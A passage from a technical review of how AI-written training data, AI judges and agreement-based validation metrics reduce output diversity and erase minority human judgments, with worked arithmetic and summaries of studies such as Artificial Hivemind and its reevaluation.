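Majority voting also helps less when a model's outputs are less varied. On MATH-Algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the majority answer of 16 attempts raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7. A pipeline that polls one heavily trained judge many times may likewise get less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of votes.

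PRISM has no answer key, so nobody can divide its 78% loss in this way. Some of the base model's variety on PRISM was probably rambling or irrelevant text that few people would miss. HumanEval shows how large that part can be, but results on programming tasks are a poor guide to questions of value. The measurements also can't identify whether any views became rarer, or which ones.

### The role of AI-written and AI-judged data

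Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the about 2.3 million examples in Think's fine-tuning data. By the end of fine-tuning, before DPO began, the lineage had lost 62% of its embedding distance. A large loss of variety can therefore follow training on text from AI teachers, even when no judge has compared two responses.

A model that inherits a narrow range of answers can regain some diversity if the next round of training data is broader. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On the median task, this restored 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost, but DPO then removed most of that gain.

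Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but the two datasets differed in other ways. Instruct's data left out the reasoning traces and added examples of calling software functions. No lineage learned from a matched set of human-written answers, so the study can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of using few authors of any kind.

The effect of AI labels is also hard to isolate at the preference stage. Instruct's DPO data included pairs judged by a GPT model, while Think's did not, and diversity fell 23% in Instruct at that stage compared with 4% in Think. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to Think having much less diversity left to lose. DPO also tends to concentrate a model's answers regardless of who supplies the labels. Measuring the judge's effect would require training two copies of the same model on the same pairs, one with AI labels and the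 other with human labels.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report that different models often give very similar answers. Combining answers or verdicts from several models may therefore do little to restore variety. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each of those 100 requests 50 times at temperature 1.

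When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own style, all 50 would have come from one model.

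In the paper's best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. Their answers formed two groups in a two-dimensional plot, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### The reevaluation

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much these results show. The researchers ran the metaphor task, with time and 11 other topics, on 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained the answers of 43 of the original models.

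They found that the two groups were largely a product of the plot, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in their own data. Clustering the full embeddings produced 4 to 52 groups per topic, depending on the method and the topic. An AI model then recorded what each answer compared time to. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, while 80.5% of the new ones used a river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it makes models look more uniform than most topics would.

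The correction replaces two clusters with one dominant answer and many rare ones. This is hardly more reassuring for minority judgments, although it does mean that alternatives still exist in the output, at least across a group of models. Some of that variety is overstated, because 132 of the 750 new answers, all from five of the models, were lists of several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86.

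The second criticism concerns the comparison that makes a similarity of 0.8 look high. Jiang and colleagues set it against answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. (The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the unrelated pairs only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.)

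The count of eight models is also ambiguous. If all 25 models were indistinguishable, a random draw of 50 answers would include answers from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to the count expected from fully distinct models, and nobody has established what count 25 properly diverse writers would produce.

Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how varied people's answers to these requests are. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. The models have exaggerated a majority preference if 60% of people would choose that metaphor today, but have roughly reproduced it if 85% would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that most were AI-written.

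Several findings hold up despite the critique. Under the stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river metaphor dominated in both sets of models. The newer models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result, so individual models had not become more varied by this measure.

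The two teams also differ on remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase diversity still left 61% of pairs above 0.8, and they stress changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers that a labeler could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the answers. Rewording could bring more minority answers into the pool that a judge selects from, but it does not affect which ones the judge prefers.

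### Ratings of answers that people dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine the part of *Artificial Hivemind* closest to AI labeling, which compares AI ratings with human ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human votes on each of 500 pairs of answers, whereas most preference datasets have three to five votes per pair. The votes were often widely spread. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between people's average preference and the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers. They repeated this for the 325 pairs that most people considered similar in quality, and for the 325 with the most disagreement.

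| Reward model | All pairs | Most similar in quality | Most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When GPT-4o judged overall quality, its agreement with human ratings fell from 0.24 on all pairs to 0.20 on the similar ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges match human ratings less closely when people disagree or like both answers about equally.

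Part of this drop would occur with any judge. When people split almost evenly on every pair, the average preferences are all close to zero, and much of the remaining difference between pairs is due to chance. With 25 raters, the standard error on a 60–40 split is about ten percentage points. A fairer standard would be how well half the raters predict the other half on the same pairs.

The low correlations on all 500 pairs are harder to explain away. Scores based only on perplexity, from ordinary language models not trained as judges, correlated with human preferences at 0.31 to 0.46. All of these correlations were higher than those for GPT-4o's ratings and five of the six reward models, even though the researchers had chosen the reward models for their high rank on RewardBench.

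The test also provides little evidence about whether a judge preserves disagreement, because its target is the average human preference. Like a reward model's score gap, that average can't distinguish two responses that everyone considers equally good from two that split people evenly.

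## Why accuracy and agreement scores do not show the loss

Developers usually check an AI judge by counting how often its labels match human ones. This works for questions with one right answer, because a judge that matches people more often makes fewer mistakes. When people disagree, the judge that matches most often is one that never gives the minority's answer.

### The agreement arithmetic

If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B, a judge that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. Two random raters agree only 52% of the time, since both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A judge that reproduced the human split by answering A 60% of the time would also score 52%, eight points lower than the judge that never gives the answer 40 of the raters chose.

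If a share *p* of raters prefers A and the judge answers A with probability *q*, then

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

This is a straight line in *q* that slopes upward whenever *p* is above ½, so the best value of *q* is 1 whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

Over the 100 comparisons of the running example, a judge that always gives the modal answer agrees with a random rater 88% of the time. A judge that matches the human distribution agrees 0.8 × 90.5% + 0.2 × 52%, or about 83%, of the time. The gap widens when raters' answers are pooled into majority labels, against which the modal judge scores 100% and the matching judge 88%. Yet the modal judge's labels have zero entropy, while the matching judge's keep the raters' 0.42 bits. The modal judge still scores higher after correcting for chance. If developers shuffle the responses so that A and B win equally often,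 chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.76 for the modal judge and 0.66 for the matching one.

The next table shows the example over three rounds of five-vote labels, starting from a judge that matches the raters. Each judge gives one sampled verdict per comparison.

| | First judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Argmax labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random rater | 82.8% | 86.6% | 87.3% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
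| Accuracy against majority labels | 88.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Mean label entropy (bits) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Mean distance to the human split | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

To a team that tracks only the top two rows, the judges seem to improve steadily. Perplexity was misleading in the same way in the GPT-2 chain described earlier. If the team scores each judge's most probable answer instead of a sampled one, accuracy is 100% in every column and the judges appear not to change.

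Drift is just as hard to see when labels are sampled. Even once every comparison has a single fixed label, expected agreement with a random rater is still 82.8% and expected accuracy is still 88%, because both depend only on the average *q*, which sampling preserves.

Comparing a judge with its predecessor is worse than either check. On the 60–40 items, a new judge's verdict matches the label it trained on 57% of the time after one round, 70% after two and 91% after three. The match rate rises only because the labels become easier to predict. Wyllie and colleagues' classifiers scored almost 100% against their predecessors' labels for a similar reason. A model can copy a consistent labeler very well, even one that has moved far from the original data.

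### Judges that seem to beat people

The arithmetic implies that a judge will look best relative to people on the items people dispute. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found this in several datasets. In one, MNLI, five people each decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled the same 10,000 pairs, and the paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

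| Items | Share of items | Between human raters | Between the judge and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

In the top row, the judge seems about as good as a person, but it fell well short of the raters on the items where they all agreed and seemed to beat them only where they disagreed. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a judge that approximated the majority would do best on the unanimous items and match the raters there. They saw the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in preferences between chatbot answers.

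Even a random labeler can appear to outperform human raters, as tests with synthetic data have shown. Suppose two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. They agree with each other 0% of the time, but any third answer, even a coin toss, matches one of them. The coin's average agreement with the raters is therefore 50%, which makes it look like a better labeler than either of them.

Their data also contain a more direct sign of lost disagreement. They sampled 20 labels per item from the judge at temperature 1 and measured its agreement with itself. On the items where the human raters barely agreed (0.04), the judge's agreement with itself was 0.93. Part of that consistency comes from a sampling setting (top-p of 0.8) that discards the least probable answers, so a minority answer with a probability of 15% could not have appeared. But labeling pipelines use such settings too.

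In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this apparent advantage remains under a fairer comparison. (This is a different He from the one in the iterative self-training study.) They reanalyzed three software engineering datasets in which people rated code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) and code readability.

Comparisons between an AI judge and human raters are unfair partly because evaluators compare the judge with a pooled label, which averages out individual quirks, but compare people with one another's individual ratings. He et al. therefore built a matched baseline by holding out each rater in turn and scoring that person against the median of the others. On the half of the commit messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change had an alpha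 of 0.63 with the pooled label. Agreement between raters was only 0.40, so GPT-4 seemed far ahead. But the matched baseline was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over it was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4 with individual raters instead gave it a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

A subtler problem is that the way disputed items are selected can inflate the judge's lead. Items count as disputed because the human raters disagreed on them, so those raters' agreement there is bound to be low. The judge's ratings played no part in the selection, so its scores aren't lowered in the same way. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 when judging whether a summary covered the content. When a held-out person took the judge's place and the other two raters determined which summaries counted as disputed, that person led by 0.48 on Java code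 and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items.

Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline, though the gap for readability was not significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. These judges evidently still make many ordinary mistakes, and on items where people agree, a higher score would be a real improvement.

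The controls remove unearned credit from a judge's score, but they would not expose a judge that erases minority judgments. In the running example, with a large panel, a held-out rater matches the majority of the others 88% of the time, while the modal judge matches it 100% of the time. A better baseline could not remove the modal judge's advantage, because that advantage comes from using the majority as the target.

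He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, a single score for developers that compares the judge with individual raters. A score of 0 corresponds to random ratings and 1 to the agreement among people. The metric weights each item by how much closer raters are to one another than a random scorer is to them, so the most disputed items count for little or nothing. This weighting is sensible for finding mistakes. In the running example, again with the responses shuffled, a 95–5 item has a weight of 0.405 and a 60–40 item has a weight of 0.02, so the 20 disputed comparisons receive about 1% of the total weight. The modal judge then scores 1.11, and the judge that matches the raters scores 1.00. He and colleagues caution that a score above 1 does not necessarily mean more accurate judgments, and in this example the excess comes entirely from leaving out dissent.

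### How the metric decides which judge developers choose

Developers often test several judges and keep the one with the highest score, so a metric that favors the most common answers also influences which model does the labeling.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proved a version of this for their own test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or the omitted person agrees better with the rest. It requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labeled items. They compare models that pass by the average probability that the model does at least as well as the person it would replace. They prove that when the test scores labels by accuracy, the optimal judge predicts the majority vote on every item, which gives it an average probability of 1.

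With two labels, a judge that gives the majority's answer ties if the omitted annotator voted with the majority. If the annotator dissented, the judge agrees with more of the remaining people and wins. A judge that reproduces the human distribution loses whenever it draws the minority answer and the omitted annotator holds the majority view. With a large panel, that happens on 24% of draws for a 60–40 item and about 5% for a 95–5 item, so it scores 0.91 over the running example. Both judges could pass the test, but a developer choosing between them would take the one that gives the majority answer. Calderon and colleagues recognize this problem and offer a modified procedure for subjective tasks that gives minority opinions more emphasis.

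Agreement scores also depend on how evaluators ask people for labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish a forced choice, in which the rater picks one answer, from a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. A 60–40 split in forced choices could come from 60 people who accept only A and 40 who accept only B, or from 100 people who accept both and happen to pick A somewhat more often. The researchers prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish these cases, even if raters never make errors. A model may also resolve the same ambiguity differently from people, for instance by habitually picking "yes" when both answers are defensible, and the agreement score then counts a disagreement that doesn't exist.

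The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Standard forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the paper's response-set method.

A toxicity example in the earlier version shows how the best choice of model can change. Five models rated online comments, and the researchers measured how often each made the same block-or-allow decision as the human raters. The human data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people in that group would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the majority label whatever they assumed. If the share was zero, Sonnet also matched the most human decisions, at 61%. If it was 40%, Sonnet matched only 42%, while Mistral Small matched all of them.

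Measures that compare whole distributions were not reliably better. With the assumed share at zero, mean squared error selected Mistral Small, which matched people on only 6% of decisions. That figure rose to 100% as the assumed share increased, as one would expect when a model calls almost everything toxic and the human reference moves toward it. A judge whose probabilities are close to people's on average can still fall on the wrong side of a cutoff, so developers need to know whether they want a distribution or a decision before they choose a metric.

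### Agreement with which people

An agreement score also depends on who provided the human ratings. For the SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the scores of one AI judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with both groups' ratings. Averaged over coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

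Across six models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. A weak judge would not explain the low correlation with the crowd, since the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Any one crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random.

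A common safeguard is to estimate how reliable a panel's average is and adjust the judge's correlation for the noise. It fails here because the reliability estimate detects inconsistency within a panel, but not a consistent difference between panels. For coherence, reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so evaluators who made the adjustment would treat both averages as sound targets.

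The cause of the divergence between the experts and the crowd is unknown, so it does not show that the judge suppressed a legitimate crowd opinion. The crowd's ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, which is odd for a measure of summary quality. The experts saw one another's scores before their second round, but the crowdworkers did not. Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right.

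Panels also differ on preference data, though less. Each pair in MultiPref has two votes from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two panels still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

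Chance accounts for some of these reversals. In the running example, two pairs of raters drawn from the same population would name opposite winners on 3.8% of the items where each pair agrees internally. Almost all of those reversals would be on the 60–40 comparisons. The 9.2% is therefore evidence that experts and crowdworkers differ, but it doesn't measure how much.

A stable leaderboard is poor evidence that a judge's individual labels are sound. Despite the reversals, ranking six chatbots by win rate gave the same order with either panel's labels, because opposite errors largely cancel in an average. Jha estimates that switching panels would have had a 28% chance of changing the order for six models, 86% for ten and more than 99.9% for twenty, if the models were evenly spaced over the same range. A reward model is trained on the label for each pair, so the reversed labels do not cancel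 before they reach it.

Three open-weight judges agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. Counting all pairs reduced the gap to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. Presentation had much larger effects. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, and one judge gave the same label only 47% of the time when just the output format changed. This variation lowers a judge's agreement with itself but doesn't represent anybody's view, so the spread in a judge's verdicts is worth measuring only after averaging over order and holding the format fixed.

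### When the human reference moves

So far the human labels have stayed fixed while the judge changed. But many teams save effort by showing annotators a model's label and asking them to confirm or correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as why someone had decided to get a COVID vaccine. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from New York without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

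When annotators worked without suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form presented them. All five annotators chose 8% of the proposed labels without suggestions and as many as 38% with them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but did not work faster.

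The models scored much higher against labels from annotators who had seen their suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its text suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were exactly the same. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions.

The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decision on data. Annotators with GPT-4's help found 19, which turned a rare motive into one of the most common. Unassisted annotators may have overlooked some of the additional excerpts, since they had a long list of themes to check. The study has no answer key, so it can't show whether the assisted annotators were catching missed cases or deferring to GPT-4. The distinction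 matters less for minority judgments, because when dissenters defer, their view disappears from the data whatever their reason.

Suppose half the dissenters in the running example adopt the judge's modal answer when they see it. The 60–40 items become 80–20, and the 95–5 items become 97.5–2.5. The modal judge's agreement with a random rater rises from 88% to 94%. Its measured distance to the human distribution falls by half, from 0.12 to 0.06, so even a measure designed to detect lost dissent would show an improvement. Adding fresh human labels to each round counteracts drift when those labels are independent, but it would help less when annotators have seen the judge's answer. Annotators therefore have to label at least part of the data before they see any model's answer.

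### Measures that reveal the loss

When independent human labels are available, a few measures can show the loss that agreement scores do not. The next table reports these measures separately for the two groups of comparisons in the running example, over the same three rounds of five-vote labels.

| | First judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label entropy, 95–5 items (bits) | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
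| Label entropy, 60–40 items (bits) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Distance to the human split, 95–5 items | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance to the human split, 60–40 items | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Agreement with a random rater, 95–5 items | 90.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Agreement with a random rater, 60–40 items | 52.0% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 59.0% |

**Entropy by round** is the easiest measure to track, because computing the judge's entropy requires no human raters. A developer can compute it on a fixed set of items in every round, before the pipeline stores any labels. A fall shows that the judge's labels are becoming less varied, but not whether they should be. Determining that requires comparison with the human raters' entropy, which small panels underestimate. On a 60–40 item with a true entropy of 0.97 bits, the votes of three raters give 0.66 bits on average, five raters give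 0.80, and twenty give about 0.93. A judge that has lost a third of its entropy on such an item could therefore appear to match a three-person panel.

**Distance to the human distribution**, the measure behind SimBench's scores, requires more raters. With five votes on a 60–40 item, a judge that matches the population perfectly appears off by 0.17 on average, nearly as much as the real distance after two rounds. This error falls to about 0.08 with 25 raters and 0.04 with 100. Averaging over thousands of items doesn't remove it, because random errors in small panels increase the average distance instead of canceling out.

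**Splitting results by human agreement** shows where the loss occurs if developers split the distance as well as the agreement score. In the example, agreement with a random rater rises in both groups, so splitting that score alone doesn't reveal the loss. The distance after three rounds is 0.11 overall, but 0.05 on the lopsided items and 0.35 on the disputed ones.

Real datasets don't mark which items are disputed. If developers sort items by three votes each and count any split vote as a dispute, only 56% of the "disputed" group will be 60–40 items. An argmax judge's distance would then be 0.25 in that group and 0.08 in the other, instead of the true 0.40 and 0.05. The contrast is weaker but still visible, as long as developers measure the distance against votes from raters who didn't sort the items. He and colleagues separate raters this way in one of their controls, which requires at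 least six raters per item, three to sort and three to measure. Their matched baseline requires at least four.

Developers with only two human labels per item can still measure the loss over a whole dataset by combining three agreement rates: between two people (HH), between two independent verdicts from the judge (JJ), and between the judge and a person (JH). For two possible labels,

HH + JJ − 2 × JH = 2 × the average of (p − q)²

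where *p* and *q* are again the human and judge shares for A on each item. The result is zero only if the judge matches the human split everywhere, and small panels don't inflate it. For the judge that reproduces the raters' distribution, all three rates are 0.828, so it comes to 0.828 + 0.828 − 1.656 = 0. For the modal judge, it is 0.828 + 1 − 1.76 = 0.068. After complete drift under sampled labels, it is 0.828 + 1 − 1.656 = 0.172, although the ordinary agreement score, JH, never moved.

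A judge that always gives the same verdict on an item adds to this total only when both raters disagree with it. In the running example, that happens on 3.4% of comparisons when the judge is modal. A test set of 100 comparisons would contain three or four such cases, too few to rely on, while a set of 1,000 would contain about 34.

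## When convergence removes noise and when it removes values

A fall in label entropy is an improvement if the lost labels were mistakes. Similarly, some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. Researchers who study noisy labels have shown that a model can clean up its own training data, and their arguments apply to much of what AI judges label. But the same methods do harm when people disagree for good reasons, and the stored labels alone are usually not enough to tell whether a disagreement came from good reasons or from mistakes.

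### The case for convergence

Suppose response A is better than response B, for example because B contains a false statement, and each rater correctly picks A 60% of the time. The majority of five raters is then right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98%. The 68% comes from the same formula as A's share after one round of five-vote labels. Here, though, the judgments that disappear are errors, and a judge that reproduced the 60–40 split would be wrong 40% of the time.

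A model can even improve by training on nothing but its own argmax labels. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple classifier that separates two classes with a gap between them. Each stored label is wrong with a probability below one half, independently of the others. The first model averages the items' features, weighted by their labels. Wrong labels partly cancel right ones, so if 40% are wrong, only a fifth of the signal remains. With enough examples, that still points the model in roughly the right direction.

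The model then relabels its own training set. It correctly labels items far from the class boundary, even if their original labels were wrong, and the remaining mistakes cluster near the boundary. A second model trained on these cleaner labels is more accurate than the first.

The proof requires heavy label noise and enough examples for the first model to be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Retraining helps more as the noise gets heavier or the gap between classes gets wider. In an illustration with well-separated classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same amount of noise but a narrow gap, it didn't help.

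Das and colleagues also tested retraining on images whose labels they had randomly altered to keep the true labels private. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, 33% of the labels were still correct. A model trained on them classified 57.8% of the test images correctly, and retraining on all its own predictions raised this to 60.1%. Retraining only on the 31% of images where the prediction matched the stored label gave 63.8%. The predictions were right for 76% of those images, compared with 59% of the full set.

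A follow-up paper, *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025), derives the best way to combine a stored label with the model's prediction, which amounts to adding up evidence in log-odds. If a fraction *e* of labels is wrong, a stored label adds ln((1 − e)/e) to the log-odds of its class. With 40% of labels wrong, that is 0.405, so a stored B only slightly weakens the case for A. If the model's own evidence gives A a probability of 80%, a stored B lowers the combined target for A to 73%.

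### Self-distillation as label averaging

Self-distillation is repeated training on a model's own soft labels. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show that it works by averaging labels across items that look alike to the model. In their idealized setting, items with the same true label have similar features, every label is equally common overall, and a penalty keeps the model's weights small. The output for a training item after *t* rounds, counting the first model as round 1, is

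aᵗ × (the item's own label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (the average label of similar items) + (1 − bᵗ) × (equal shares)

The constants *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. Because *a* is smaller than *b*, the item's own label fades first and the group's average takes over. The next table gives the probability of A for a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, values chosen for illustration. The first two columns of results are for items in a group whose labels split 60–40.

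| Round | Item labeled A | Item labeled B | Mean of the 60–40 group | Mean of a 95–5 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 29.5% | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 44.0% | 59.0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 51.1% | 58.6% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 57.3% | 56.5% | 57.0% | 81.4% |
| 20 | 53.6% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| 50 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 53.5% |

If A is the true label throughout the group, then by the third round A is the most probable label even for items originally mislabeled B, so taking the argmax labels every item correctly. In general, this requires the true label's share to exceed that of any other label by more than 1/((b/a)ᵗ − 1). A 60–40 group meets this condition in round 3 and a 95–5 group in round 2.

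Further rounds push the outputs toward equal shares, whereas voting and sharpening push them toward the modal answer. The weight penalty causes this by flattening the outputs a little each round, until the right answer's lead is too small to be useful. Without the penalty, *a* and *b* would both be 1 and the labels would never change, as in the idealized map for soft labels. Self-distillation on soft labels therefore exaggerates minority judgments. A 5% minority looks like 34% by round 20, and it disappears only when someone takes the argmax.

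The gains on real images were smaller than in the theory. When Jeong and Chung replaced 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.8% after one distillation and 45.3% after three. Averaging can help despite this much noise because the wrong labels are spread over 99 categories, so the true label is still much more common than any single wrong one. Accuracy reached 47.5% when they kept each item's two most probable labels and gave each a weight of one half. With only two possible labels, as in most preference data, that method would make every comparison a tie.

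### Hard labels for steps in a proof

Another argument for hard labels comes from process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. To label each step, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model complete the solution eight times from that step. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right final answer. The hard label was "correct" if at least one completion reached it.

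With 3 million training examples, the two formats performed about equally well. The researchers then kept only the examples where an AI judge and the eight attempts agreed on where the solution went wrong, which left 1.5 million. On this filtered set, hard labels did substantially better, both at finding errors and at choosing among finished solutions. The researchers attribute this to each step being either correct or incorrect. A soft label of 0.5 on a correct step mainly reflects how hard the rest of the problem is for the model, which eight attempts measure only roughly.

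Consensus filtering suits this task because its two sources make different kinds of mistakes, and one source is tied to a known final answer. A judge that takes a vote among its own verdicts has no known answer to tie them to.

However, the result doesn't support majority labels. One success in eight was enough to count a step as correct, and performance got worse as that threshold rose. A majority rule would have marked many sound steps as wrong.

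### The assumption of one true label

All these methods assume that each item has one true label and that any other label is noise. This was true by construction in the experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. The assumption is also reasonable for mathematics and for many cases where two responses differ on facts.

Now suppose two comparisons look alike to the model. In each, a user asks about physically disciplining a pet, and response A answers while response B declines. The first rater picks A because they think a chatbot should answer, and the second picks B because they think it shouldn't. Across 1,000 such comparisons, raters pick A 600 times and B 400 times without any of them making a mistake.

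Self-distillation averages these labels as before. By round 3, the second comparison leans toward A at 51.1%, so the argmax label is A and the rater's answer is lost. Consensus-based retraining drops the comparison because its label doesn't match the prediction. If 400 raters had misread the question instead, the data would be identical, so no algorithm that sees only the items and their labels can correct the errors in that case and keep the opinions in this one.

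These methods also have the most effect where opinion is most divided. In Das and colleagues' theory, the benefit is largest when nearly half the labels are "wrong". In Javanmard and colleagues' formula, a dissenting label has a weight of 2.94 when 5% of labels are wrong but 0.405 when 40% are. So if a developer mistakes divided opinion for noise, each dissenting label counts for less as the number of dissenters grows.

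Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so some noise-correction methods treat labels that are hard for a model to fit as suspect. *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets* (2023) warns that minority opinions also look suspect to these methods, because they are hard to fit for the same reason. It proposes having the network predict each annotator's labels separately, so that the correction compares each person's answers with their own other answers. This requires knowing who gave each label, which pooled datasets don't record.

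### Asking the same rater again

The simplest way to tell an error from an opinion is to ask the same raters the question again later. If raters hold firm views but record the opposite view with probability *e*, they give the same answer twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². Raters with settled opinions would nearly always repeat their answers, while raters who all chose at random with the same 60–40 odds would do so 52% of the time.

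In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had first rated it only slightly better. Under the formula, 68% implies a slip rate of 20%. That is a lot of noise, although some participants may have changed their minds or been nearly indifferent, and the sample is small.

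Random slips can explain a small minority much more easily than a large one. At a slip rate of 5%, a true split of 100–0 would appear as 95–5, so errors could account for all of the dissent. A true split of 61–39 would appear as 60–40. Even at a slip rate of 20%, a 60–40 result would imply a true split of about 67–33, so a third of the raters would still disagree with the majority. Slips alone can produce a 60–40 split only if each rater gets the answer wrong 40% of the time, and a repeat test would detect that.

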